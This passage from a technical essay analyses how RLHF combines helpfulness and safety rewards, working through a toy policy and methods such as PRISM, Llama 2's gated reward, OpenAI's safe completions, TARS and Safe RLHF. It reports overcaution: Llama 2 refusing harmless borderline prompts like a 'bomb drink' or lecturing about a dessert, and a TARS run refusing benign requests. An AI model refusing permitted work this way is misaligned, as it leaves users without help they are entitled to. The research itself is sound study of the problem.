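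Suppose instead that the policy has a separate comply-logit for each type of prompt, u for harmless prompts and v for harmful ones. The optimum is u = 1 and v = −2. The policy then complies with 73% of harmless prompts and 12% of harmful ones, the same rates as the shared version, in which b acts on every prompt.

No parameter in the separate version holds the safety component. The parameter v is −2 because helpfulness adds 1 and safety subtracts 3, but it would also be −2 if helpfulness added 2 and safety subtracted 4. The separate version is equally consistent with the single-rule description from the opening dispute, in which one reward model gives 1 point for complying with harmless requests and −2 for complying with harmful ones, and the other gives nothing.

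Its training history is also different. The first gradient is 0.125 for u and −0.25 for v, so compliance on harmless prompts rises from the first step, with no early period of over-refusal. Researchers could therefore use records of the policy during training to tell the two versions apart, even though the finished policies behave identically.

The two versions have the same finished behaviour and are one policy written in different coordinates, with b = u and w = v − u. The separate version therefore still contains the safety margin, as the difference v − u = −3, and anyone who sets v equal to u removes it. But the choice of coordinates matters once someone alters a parameter or trains the policy further. Gradient descent on u and v gives different results from gradient descent on b and w. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the same distinction for neural networks in general,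 noting that two representations can agree in all observed behaviour and still disagree under intervention.

### Interventions that tell the versions apart

The table gives compliance on harmless prompts, then on harmful prompts, after several interventions. In the two retraining rows, the KL penalty still uses the original reference policy.

| Intervention | Shared version (b, w) | Separate version (u, v) |
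|---|---|---|
| None | 73% / 12% | 73% / 12% |
| Set w or v to zero | 73% / 73% | 73% / 50% |
| Set b or u to zero | 50% / 5% | 50% / 12% |
| Double the helpfulness reward, retrain on harmless prompts only | 88% / 27% | 88% / 12% |
| Raise the harm penalty from 3 to 4, retrain on harmful prompts only | 62% / 5% | 73% / 5% |

In neuroscience, a double dissociation is a pair of lesions, each of which damages a different function and spares the other. The separate version does very well by that standard. Setting v to zero removes much of the refusal of harmful requests and doesn't affect responses to harmless prompts, while setting u to zero reduces ordinary helpfulness and leaves those refusals intact. The separate version still has no safety component, because a double dissociation can show that a network handles two kinds of prompt separately without showing that it handles two rewards separately.

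The compliance rate after the lesion is a better indication. Removing w from the shared version leaves its helpfulness in place, so it complies with harmful requests 73% of the time, just as it does with other requests. The separate version falls back to the reference policy's 50% when v is removed. An experimenter who disables refusal in a real model should therefore check whether it then answers dangerous questions as competently as ordinary ones.

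Retraining on harmless prompts gives an even clearer test. If complying becomes worth 2 points, the optimal comply-logit for harmful prompts is 2 − 3 = −1, which means 27% compliance. The shared version reaches exactly this figure without seeing a harmful prompt, because b carries the change over. The separate version stays at 12%. (In this case the shared version generalises correctly and becomes more dangerous by doing so.)

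Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a test of the same kind on real networks. They built small networks by hand to compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that a single later weight could set the slope on both sides. They also trained networks of the same architecture to match the function. They then trained both kinds on positive inputs only, changing the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, and measured the error on negative inputs after 20 cycles. The hand-built networks kept the two sides consistent much better than the networks that had learned the function through training.

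However, the hand-built networks had this advantage only if the target slope changed gradually, in about five or more stages, and they lost it when the new target was an unrelated sawtooth wave. The result in the last row of the table has a similar cause. The shared version could meet the higher harm penalty by changing w alone, but b and w receive the same gradient on harmful prompts, so each falls by 0.5 and harmless compliance drops to 62%. Further training on safety data can therefore undo the separation in a policy that starts with a separate safety parameter.

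### What real networks are likely to learn

A language model has billions of parameters and could organise its choices either way, or in some mixture. Theory gives one reason to expect sharing. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch pathways on or off for each input and everything else is linear. Their networks had to route several types of input to several types of output, and could do so with a dedicated pathway for every combination or with one hidden layer shared by all of them. The shared layer receives an update from every combination, so it learns faster and leaves little error for the dedicated pathways to correct. Networks trained on about 40% of the combinations could handle the rest, and the pattern also held for transformed images of handwritten digits and everyday objects.

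By this logic, anything the policy needs on most prompts, such as understanding the question and writing clearly, should end up in shared machinery, as b does in the shared version. This is less certain for the willingness to comply, because all the combinations in that study required the same underlying mapping, whereas harmless and harmful prompts pull b in opposite directions.

Sharing also depends heavily on the initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found that it emerged only when the weights started small. Networks with large initial weights learned the training combinations equally well but kept a distinct representation for each input type and failed on new combinations. This happens because strong random connections already provide enough features to solve the task, so training barely changes them. Reinforcement learning on a language model also starts from strong features, but pretraining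 has shaped them and some may already be shared. The theory does not cover that case, so it is a poor basis for predicting separate pathways there.

The two-cue example suggests what pretrained features could do. If the network had no way to detect harm, both types of prompt would share one comply-logit, which would settle at −0.5, and the policy would comply with 38% of all prompts. If the harm feature were three times as strong as in the original example, the same change in w would have a larger effect, and with suitably small steps compliance with harmless prompts would never fall below 49%. A clear harm feature from pretraining should therefore make it easier to learn a separate sub-policy for harmful requests and reduce the side effects during training. The feature alone would not determine which of the two versions applies, since a network can use it to adjust a common tendency to comply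 or to switch to a different one.

Several experiments suggest that ordinary training produces networks that reuse less of their internal structure than they could. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used learned masks to identify the weights a network needs for a particular function, and found that common architectures failed to reuse submodules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing one particular weight opened and closed the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent showed no symmetry until its final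 layer, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. A fractured policy would resemble the separate version, with one helpfulness habit for recipes and another for chemistry. Their example is GPT-3, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Six trials of a model released in 2020 are weak evidence. The skull networks also differ greatly from language models, as each one learns a single image, and Kumar and colleagues present their claim about large models as a hypothesis.

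Later work adds some support for the idea that organisation matters. Lehman and Stanley repeated their retraining test on Picbreeder networks, training only part of each image for 30 cycles, and found that the bred networks preserved the rest of the picture better than the copies did. When they gave the bred networks extra neurons, forgetting increased with each addition, probably because training used the spare capacity to build new shortcuts. Language models have much spare capacity, so if this result carries over to them, it favours fracture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training loss meant to encourage factored representations, which would hardly be necessary if standard training produced them reliably.

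A network can also look more tangled than it is, because its functions may be separated along directions that combine many neurons rather than in distinct sets of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested for this in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and picked two that require no common computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with one type of activation function, lesions to individual neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 after a rotation of the coordinates and to 0.47 after a more general linear transformation.

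Saha and colleagues report similar subspaces for grammar and meaning in language models. They checked which sentences lay close together in each subspace but did not lesion them, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the model uses it separately. Their clearest result also comes from two tasks that have nothing in common. Helpfulness and safety are a harder case because both bear on the same decision about the same prompt.

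These findings seem to conflict with those of Kumar and colleagues, but both groups could be right about the same network because they tested for different things. Saha and colleagues asked whether two tasks use different parts of a network, while Kumar and colleagues asked whether one regularity has a single representation. Kumar and colleagues thought a rotation was unlikely to reveal order in the skull copy, partly because random directions in its weights gave equally disordered changes. The separate version of the two-cue policy passes the test for different parts but fails the test for a single representation.

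Training conditions also affect whether modules form. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived exact conditions for modules to form in a simple class of networks whose activity is nonnegative and penalized for energy use. The conditions depend on the range of values that the inputs take together and do not require statistical independence. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be training data that includes both harmful and harmless requests, each with and without useful answers. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that increasing a coefficient meant to encourage sparse connections led reinforcement learning policies to form separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement, but raising it too far made performance collapse. The RLHF objectives for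 Llama 2 and Safe RLHF include no comparable term, so this example shows that a policy can form modules under such pressure but gives little evidence about what happens without it.

The evidence makes it likely that some general skills are shared, but it does not show how the comply-or-refuse decision is organised. Only experiments on the trained models can determine that.

### Building one policy for each reward

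Developers do not have to leave the matter to chance. Liang and colleagues, whose objection to mixing rewards came up in connection with GDPO, designed a method called PRISM that trains a separate policy for each reward and combines the policies afterwards. Liang and colleagues start from the product form of the optimum. They add a penalty for responses that fail badly on any one reward and require the reward weights minus the penalty's weight to equal 1, so that the powers of the reference policy cancel. The optimum is then

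π* ∝ (π_h^α₁ × π_s^α₂) / π_neg^γ,

where α₁ and α₂ are the weights on the helpfulness and safety policies and γ is the weight on a "negative" policy that has learned to produce failures.

Three full language models would take a lot of compute, so PRISM uses one model with three learned prefixes, short sequences of numbers that precede the response and determine which policy the model follows. For every token, the model computes a set of logits for each policy, adds the weighted helpfulness and safety logits, and subtracts the negative policy's logits. During training, the helpfulness and safety scores each update their own prefix and the shared model. Training the negative policy updates only its own prefix, so that the shared model doesn't learn to fail.

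Combining policies token by token approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose two equally weighted policies each start with token A or B half the time. After A they agree completely, but after B one continues with C 90% of the time and the other only 10%. Multiplying whole responses gives A 62.5% of the probability, because no response that begins with B is likely under both policies. The token-by-token rule chooses A only half the time because it doesn't account for the later disagreement. Liang and colleagues partly compensate for this by sampling their training responses from the combined policy.

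PRISM and other methods were compared by using each to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a helpfulness reward model and a safety cost model. The table gives usefulness and then harmlessness scores on three prompt sets, and higher is better for both.

| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewards added | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GRPO, rewards multiplied | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
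| GDPO | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

PRISM scored highest on both measures in all three sets, but it led ordinary summed GRPO by only 0.02 to 0.16 points. The scores are for one small model and come from the same kinds of reward model used in training. There is no measure of variation between runs and no score for the model before training. It is hard to say whether people would notice the difference. The other three methods scored almost the same, so in this setting it made little difference whether the rewards were added, multiplied or normalised separately.

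Tool-calling experiments show more clearly what the separate policies contribute. Replacing them with one shared positive policy lowered strict accuracy from 36.20% to 34.38% and correct formatting from 95.23% to 94.03%. The loss is modest, so part of PRISM's advantage must come from elsewhere, such as the negative policy. Liang and colleagues also varied the weight given to each policy after training. Each of the three rewards, for correctness, format and length, was highest when its own policy had the largest weight. Inheritance would require this kind of independent control, but they did not report the same test for helpfulness and safety.

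The argument about the single number A does not apply to PRISM, because each reward has its own advantage and update. PRISM's success is therefore no evidence that training on a summed reward would produce a policy with separate parts. Even in PRISM the separation is incomplete, because both rewards update the shared model, and a step that improves the helpfulness policy can change weights the safety policy depends on.

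## Llama 2's gated reward and later rewards that multiply or switch

Llama 2's gate selects one of the two reward models based on the prompt and the safety score. This changes what the policy has to learn and, in the two-cue example, which version of the policy has parameters that match the rewards.

### The rule

Both of Llama 2's reward models give scores between 0 and 1. Touvron and colleagues tagged the prompts in their dataset that might lead to unsafe responses, and then combined the safety score s and the helpfulness score h as follows:

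R_c = s if the prompt has a safety tag or s < 0.15

R_c = h otherwise.

They converted this score to its logit, log(R_c / (1 − R_c)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 back out to the whole number line. They then whitened the logits, which usually means subtracting the mean of the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. The last step subtracts the KL penalty:

R = whiten(logit(R_c)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

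The helpfulness score doesn't affect the reward on tagged prompts, and the safety score affects the reward on untagged prompts only when it is below 0.15.

On Meta's safety test set, only 55% of unsafe responses scored below the threshold (a recall of 0.55), and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). The other 45% of unsafe responses would receive their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt. For example, one response in the paper, which explains how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme, scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Its logit would be −1.32 on a tagged prompt and 3.89 on an untagged one. Most of the protection against dangerous requests therefore has to come from the tags.

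The precision figure also depends on how common unsafe responses are. About 44% of responses in the comparisons Meta collected for its safety model were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 responses to ordinary prompts were unsafe, the threshold would flag 55 of the unsafe responses and about 530 safe ones. The error rate on ordinary prompts is probably lower, because the test prompts were adversarial, but some harmless answers probably lost their helpfulness reward this way.

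### The jump at the threshold

Suppose a response to an untagged prompt scores 0.14 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. The gate uses the safety score, and the logit is −1.82. If a small edit raises the safety score to 0.16, the gate uses the helpfulness score instead, and the logit is 2.20. The reward rises by about 4 points before whitening, although the logit of the safety score has risen by only 0.16. Raising the safety score further, even to 0.95, would leave the reward unchanged.

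If the response scores only 0.05 for helpfulness, the same edit instead lowers the logit from −1.82 to −2.94. An unhelpful response therefore gets a higher reward when its safety score is just below the threshold than when it passes. This odd incentive applies only to responses that score below 0.15 for helpfulness.

On untagged prompts, the safety score affects training only while some of the policy's sampled responses score below the 0.15 threshold. A weighted sum would keep rewarding gains in safety above that threshold.

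### One whitening step for two kinds of score

Whitening comes after the gate, so safety logits from some prompts and helpfulness logits from others are normalized with one mean and one standard deviation. The shared standard deviation matters more than the shared mean, which makes little difference because PPO already subtracts an estimate of the policy's expected reward.

For example, suppose half the prompts in a batch have tags, and their logits are 3 and −3 equally often. The other half have no tags, and their logits are 1 and −1 equally often. The standard deviation of the whole batch is about 2.24, so whitening shrinks the gap between a helpful and an unhelpful response from 2 to 0.89. In a batch of only untagged prompts, the standard deviation would be 1 and the gap would stay at 2. The spread of safety scores on unrelated prompts can therefore affect how strongly the policy learns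 to be helpful.

Pooling also strengthens the KL penalty relative to helpfulness. Because β stays fixed while the helpfulness gap shrinks, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is 2.24 times as large, relative to a point of helpfulness, as it would be in the untagged batch. Touvron and colleagues whitened the scores partly to balance them against the KL penalty, but a single whitening step can only balance the two kinds of score together. Whitening therefore links helpfulness and safety across the batch, even though the gate separates them on each prompt.

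### The two-cue example with a gate

Suppose every harmful prompt in the two-cue example has a safety tag and no response to a harmless prompt falls below the threshold. Complying then earns a reward of 1 on harmless prompts and −3 on harmful ones, where the helpfulness point no longer counts. These numbers omit whitening for simplicity.

| | Summed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best comply-logits, harmless / harmful | 1 / −2 | 1 / −3 |
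| Compliance, harmless / harmful | 73% / 12% | 73% / 5% |
| Shared version | b = 1, w = −3 | b = 1, w = −4 |
| Separate version | u = 1, v = −2 | u = 1, v = −3 |

Under the summed reward, the shared version had one parameter for each reward. Under the gate, w must be −4 to produce the safety margin of −3, because b adds 1 on every prompt. The separate version now matches the rewards, since u equals the helpfulness margin and v equals the safety margin.

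The retraining test also changes, because sharing led to correct generalisation under the summed reward but leads to an error under the gated one. Suppose complying with harmless requests becomes worth 2 points and training continues on harmless prompts only. Then b rises to 2, and the shared version's comply-logit on harmful prompts rises from −3 to −2. The shared version now complies with 12% of harmful requests, although the correct rate under the gated reward is still 5%. The separate version stays at 5%.

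A gate also worsens early over-refusal in the shared version. With the same starting point and step size as before, compliance on harmless prompts falls from 50% to 44% after one step and to 40% after three. It rises back above 50% at the twelfth step, three steps later than with the summed reward.

The formula for the optimum gives the same result in general. Under a summed reward, both single-reward policies, π_h and π_s, affect every response. Under a gated reward whose threshold never applies, the optimal policy is π_s on tagged prompts and π_h on all others. A gate therefore favours a switch between two policies, while a sum favours a trade-off within one. If complying were worth 10 points for helpfulness, the comply-logit on harmful prompts would be 7 under the sum, and the policy would almost always comply, but it would still be −3 under the gate. Helpfulness can outweigh harm under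 the sum but has no effect on these prompts under the gate, which bears on whether either component counts as a drive.

The gate also weakens the objection that the split into components is arbitrary, because reward can no longer move freely between them. Adding something to h changes the reward on untagged prompts, and subtracting the same amount from s on tagged prompts does not cancel that change. Someone who knew the tags and the optimal policy could work out the helpfulness reward on untagged prompts and the safety reward on tagged ones, apart from a constant for each prompt. They could not work out how helpful the responses to tagged prompts were, because that never affected training.

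These results describe the best policy for the reward, and a network could still implement the switch with the shared version and w = −4. The policy also can't see the tags, so it has to infer from the words of a prompt which reward applies, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a fifth of the harmful prompts have no tag, and the threshold catches 55% of the compliant responses to them. If the policy cannot tell these prompts from the tagged ones, complying is worth −2.64 on average, and v settles at that value. v is then a mixture of the two rewards again, though safety makes up most of it.

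### What else shaped Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat, the finished chat model, would be the natural place to look for such a switch, but several other features of its training could have produced one or made one less distinct.

The two reward models overlapped in what they rewarded. When annotators had judged one of two responses "significantly better" on safety grounds, the helpfulness model scored that response higher 89.9% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. Even on untagged prompts, the policy would therefore usually lose reward for a clearly worse response. Including helpfulness comparisons in the safety model's training data made it more accurate when both responses were safe. Meta also told annotators that a good safe response should explain the risks and give further information where possible, so the safety score on tagged prompts probably includes some reward for being useful.

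Most of the reinforcement stage used rejection sampling rather than PPO. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions, and up to the fourth, RLHF-V4, they used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model is trained to imitate it. They then applied PPO to a model that had already been trained this way. They give the gated formula in their account of PPO, and for rejection sampling they specify only that they used the best reward model available at the time. Even if they also used the gate for rejection sampling, only the ranking of the responses would matter, so the size of the jump, the logit and the whitening would have no effect.

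Only the 70-billion-parameter model went through rejection sampling on its own responses. The smaller models trained on those responses, so they could learn by imitation to refuse some prompts and answer others before either reward affected them directly.

Safety training also began before any reinforcement learning. Annotators wrote adversarial prompts and safe responses to them, and the model learned from a few thousand of these examples. Its safe responses were soon often more detailed than the annotators' own, so the developers switched to RLHF. They later added context distillation, in which the model answers an adversarial prompt that comes with an instruction to be safe and responsible, and then trains on its answer with the instruction removed. The developers kept each new answer only if the safety reward model scored it high enough. Training on the annotators' examples and context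 distillation are other ways to teach a separate response pattern for dangerous prompts, and neither depends on the gate.

Llama 2-Chat also suggests that a policy can learn different patterns without a separate reward for each. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 responses to each of 10 creative and 10 factual prompts at a range of temperatures (higher temperatures make sampling more random). After RLHF, answers to factual questions became nearly uniform even at high temperatures, while poems and other creative responses stayed varied. The same helpfulness reward model probably scored both kinds of prompt, since neither is obviously about safety. If so, finding two sub-policies in a model is weak evidence that two rewards produced them.

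### Safety data and false refusals

The developers tested whether safety training reduces helpfulness. They compared two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one trained without them. Adding the adversarial prompts raised the safety scores and removed many of the lowest ones, while the distribution of helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

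In a second experiment, Touvron and colleagues trained six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data rose, the average safety score improved greatly and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while average helpfulness remained steady. They suggest that the model already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. The experiment shows that one network can learn both kinds of behaviour with little interference on average. It does not test the gate, because the six models came from supervised training, in which the pretrained model imitates examples for two passes through the data.

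Average scores can hide over-refusal, so the developers trained a classifier to detect false refusals and ran it on two sets of harmless prompts. One was the ordinary helpfulness test set. The other had 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but are not, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. More safety data raised the rate on both sets:

| Prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
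|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| Borderline | 15% | 27% |

This pattern fits a conditional sub-policy better than a general reluctance to help. When the shared parameter b fell in the two-cue example, the policy refused harmless requests of every kind, whereas here nearly all the extra refusals were of prompts that resemble dangerous ones. The trigger is crude, though, because a word such as "bomb" sometimes made the model refuse even a request for a "bomb drink" for a party, much like the policy in the opening section that refuses any prompt containing "kill".

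Some of this crudeness may come from the reward model. None of the six models recognised "sex in a pan" as a dessert when users asked what it tastes like. The model without safety data described a savoury dish and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The one with all the safety data lectured about sexual safety and scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If this prompt had a tag, the gated reward would be much higher for the lecture. A policy that learned to give the lecture would have inherited the safety score, errors included, but not the concern about harm that the score is meant to measure.

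### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, has no tag or threshold in its reward formula. Yuan and colleagues give each final response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

r = h × s.

A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, one that severely violates it has s = 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation falls in between. The helpfulness score covers both direct answers and useful refusals.

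Because the reward is a product, the effect of each component depends on the other. Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward when s = 1, 0.05 when s = 0.5, and nothing when s = 0. Seriously unsafe output therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, which resembles a gate. For less serious violations, more helpfulness can still make up for lower safety. A response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, slightly more than a fully compliant response (s = 1) with h = 0.4.

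Multiplying the scores also ties safety to helpfulness in a way that a sum or a gate does not. On a dangerous request, a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of h = 0 receives zero reward, the same as a full set of dangerous instructions. Training favors refusal only because a good refusal counts as indirect help. If a refusal with alternatives has h = 0.6, it receives 0.6, but that advantage would disappear if h were zero. It would be hard to attribute such a refusal to one component, and the optimal policy does not factor into a helpfulness part and a safety part as it does under a sum.

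The roast example in *Llama 2* shows how much the choice of rule matters. The prompt asks for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, and the paper gives both scores for the replies of five of the six models. The last four columns show the results of applying different rules to those scores. The sum and the gate use logits before whitening.

| Reply | Safety / helpfulness | Gate, with tag | Gate, no tag | Equal sum | Product |
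|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh jokes with a disclaimer | 0.05 / 0.65 | −2.94 | −2.94 | −2.33 | 0.03 |
| Jokes with a reminder not to hurt anyone | 0.18 / 0.66 | −1.52 | 0.66 | −0.85 | 0.12 |
| Partial refusal, then gentle jokes | 0.91 / 0.48 | 2.31 | −0.08 | 2.23 | 0.44 |
| Refusal with general advice | 0.94 / 0.41 | 2.75 | −0.36 | 2.39 | 0.39 |
| Refusal with similar advice | 0.93 / 0.38 | 2.59 | −0.49 | 2.10 | 0.35 |

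If the prompt is tagged, the gate gives the highest reward to a refusal; otherwise, it gives the highest reward to the jokes with a reminder. The sum also ranks that refusal highest, but narrowly. The product ranks the partial refusal followed by gentle jokes highest, the kind of response safe-completion training is meant to produce. These are Meta's scores for a single prompt, so they only illustrate the rules, but each reply has the same two scores in every column.

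OpenAI tested the method by comparing two models similar to o4-mini, its small reasoning model, that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to either comply or refuse, and the other to give safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe when it was plainly benign or malicious. Its safe responses were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts the gap was more than a point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers judged 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the other model. They found its responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

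The gain in helpfulness partly reflects how it was measured. The automated grader scored a bare refusal lowest and an offer of suitable alternatives higher, and training rewarded the same preference. The human results are better evidence because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. But the two models differed in their supervised examples as well as their rewards, so the comparison supports the whole method but cannot show what multiplying the scores contributed.

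The results also suggest that the policy came to rely on a different feature. Yuan and colleagues asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in neutral and in more suspicious wording. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which learned to comply or refuse, answered the neutral version in full and refused the suspicious one. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral version and offered safer help. o3's choice depended on the wording of the request, as one would expect from a switch based on prompts, while GPT-5's reasoning depended on whether its own answer would be dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so this gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

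### Weights that depend on the prompt

A weighted sum becomes more like a gate if its weights change from prompt to prompt. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pragma-VL* for models that read both images and text. GPT-4o rated example responses for helpfulness and harmlessness and chose one of five pairs of weights to suit the question. For example, a request purely about helpfulness got weights of 1 and 0, and a neutral one got 0.5 and 0.5. A reward model then learned to predict the two scores and the weighted total, but only the total was used to train the policy.

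In the two-cue example, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on harmful prompts would give a comply-logit of −1. Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 would give −2, the same as the plain sum, and weights of 0 and 1 would give −3, the same as the gate. The weights therefore determine how far the policy trades the components off or switches between them. Wen and colleagues made small random adjustments to the weights in the data because their reward model otherwise tended to settle on a fixed pair, and these adjustments move their method away from a clean switch.

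They compared it with their own version of Safe RLHF for images, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On BeaverTails-V, a set of safety questions about images, GPT-4o preferred their model to the untrained original in 62.65% of comparisons for helpfulness and 67.91% for harmlessness. The Safe RLHF version's figures were 46.85% and 57.72%. Part of the difference came from extra training to recognise dangerous images, but the model trained with the new reward and without that extra training still reached 58.50% and 65.13%. The methods also used different training procedures, so varying the weights may not explain all of the remaining gap.

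Keeping the components separate made the reward model more accurate. When two responses had clearly different ratings, it predicted which had the higher weighted total 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a version that predicted only the total. But the policy still received a single number, so the separation in the reward model gives no reason to expect separate components inside the policy.

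### Switching by prompt alone

TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a method from Carnegie Mellon University published in July 2025, uses a cleaner switch than Llama 2. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* gives its reward as

r = f × s on harmful prompts

r = f × n on harmless and ambiguous prompts.

Here f is 1 if the model puts its reasoning in the right format and 0 otherwise. The safety score s comes from a moderation tool that rates the answer for several kinds of harm. If every rating is below 0.1, s is 1. Otherwise, s is 1 minus the highest rating. The task-completion score n comes from a general preference model. TARS has no equivalent of Llama 2's threshold, so harmless prompts never use the safety score. It also avoids the pooling problem, because GRPO normalises rewards only among responses to the same prompt, and each prompt uses only one of the two scores.

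The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 examples of reasoning about harmful prompts, then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts, varying the harmful share from 10% to 90%. They measured safety against four kinds of attack and compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. At every share tested, TARS balanced safety and compliance better than further supervised training, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, or reinforcement learning without reasoning. It also did better than several larger models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a specialised defence against attacks.

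An early run left out the second branch and used only harmful prompts and the safety score. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless and ambiguous requests as well. The shared version of the two-cue policy behaves the same way when it trains on harmful prompts alone. This result suggests that the model's willingness to comply was at least partly shared between harmful and harmless prompts, and that training on harmless prompts was necessary to keep refusal from spreading.

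The researchers also reduced the model's final-layer representations of attack prompts and of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts to two dimensions. The two groups were further apart in the TARS model than in the models trained by other methods. The switch between rewards can't explain this on its own, because the model trained without reasoning used the same two rewards and separated the groups less well. The attack prompts also contained text optimised to break the model's defences, so the groups differed in more than harmfulness.

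The researchers also tested whether the separate safety score was necessary by scoring every prompt, including harmful ones, with the general preference model, which removed the switch between scores. The balance between safety and refusal was nearly the same, although the two-score version offered a wider range of balances and could reach higher safety. One reward model that already favours refusing harmful requests can therefore teach much the same conditional behaviour as two rewards and a switch.

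## Safe RLHF's changing weight on harm

Safe RLHF combines a reward score and a cost score for harm in a weighted sum, but the weight on harm changes during training. It rises while the policy is too harmful on average and falls once the policy is safe enough. Because cost has a different role from reward, one might expect training to leave a more distinct safety component in the policy than a fixed sum would.

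### The constraint and the cost model's zero

Dai and colleagues began with a strict goal: maximise expected reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out, the condition covers every response the model could possibly give, including all those it never samples in training. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced it with a limit on the average:

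maximise J_R = E[R(x, y)] subject to J_C = E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0.

Here R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost, and d sets how strict the limit on average cost is. In the first of three training rounds, d was 0, so the average cost had to be 0 or lower. In the other two, d was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

A limit of this kind only makes sense if zero cost has a fixed meaning. A score of zero has no fixed meaning in an ordinary reward model, because adding 5 points to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. Safe RLHF therefore trained its cost model on labels for which of two responses is more harmful and labels for whether each response is harmful at all. The second kind of label works like a comparison with an imaginary response on the border between harmful and harmless, which has a cost of zero. The predicted probability that a response with cost C is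 harmful is then σ(C), which is 88% for a cost of 2 and 5% for a cost of −3. On test data, the first round's cost model classified 95.62% of responses correctly as harmful or harmless, and the models from the later two rounds classified about 85% correctly.

The zero point affects the policy only through the weight on harm. Adding a constant to every cost leaves all the advantages unchanged, so the policy update would be the same at any given weight. But the constant would change J_C, and therefore the weight.

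### How the multiplier moves

The weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ. Training alternates between two updates: PPO improves the policy on R − λC with λ held still, and then λ moves according to the policy's average cost. Dai and colleagues estimate that cost with a moving average and update λ by the rule

ln λ′ = ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a learning rate. J_C is positive while the policy breaks the limit, which pushes λ up, and negative while the policy meets it, which brings λ down.

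Because of the extra λ on the right, λ changes proportionally more slowly when it is small. In the second and third rounds, α was 0.04. If J_C is 2 and λ is 1, one step raises ln λ by 0.08, so λ grows by about 8%. If λ is 0.1, the same step raises ln λ by 0.008, so λ grows by less than 1%. If J_C stayed at 2, λ would take 7 steps to double from 1 but about 114 steps to get from 0.1 to 1. The penalty would therefore recover slowly if the policy became more harmful after a long safe stretch had brought λ down. The three rounds started with λ at 1, 0.5 and 1, which are above this slow range.

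OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a code library from the same research group, gives a more common rule:

λ′ = max(λ + η · J_C, 0),

where η is the learning rate and J_C is again the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. This rule adds the same amount whether λ is large or small, and it can bring λ down to exactly zero, at which point harm has no effect on the update. Safe RLHF's λ can shrink but never reaches zero. The documentation warns that this family of methods is sensitive to the starting value and learning rate, since a large setting can leave reward low and a small one can leave the constraint broken.

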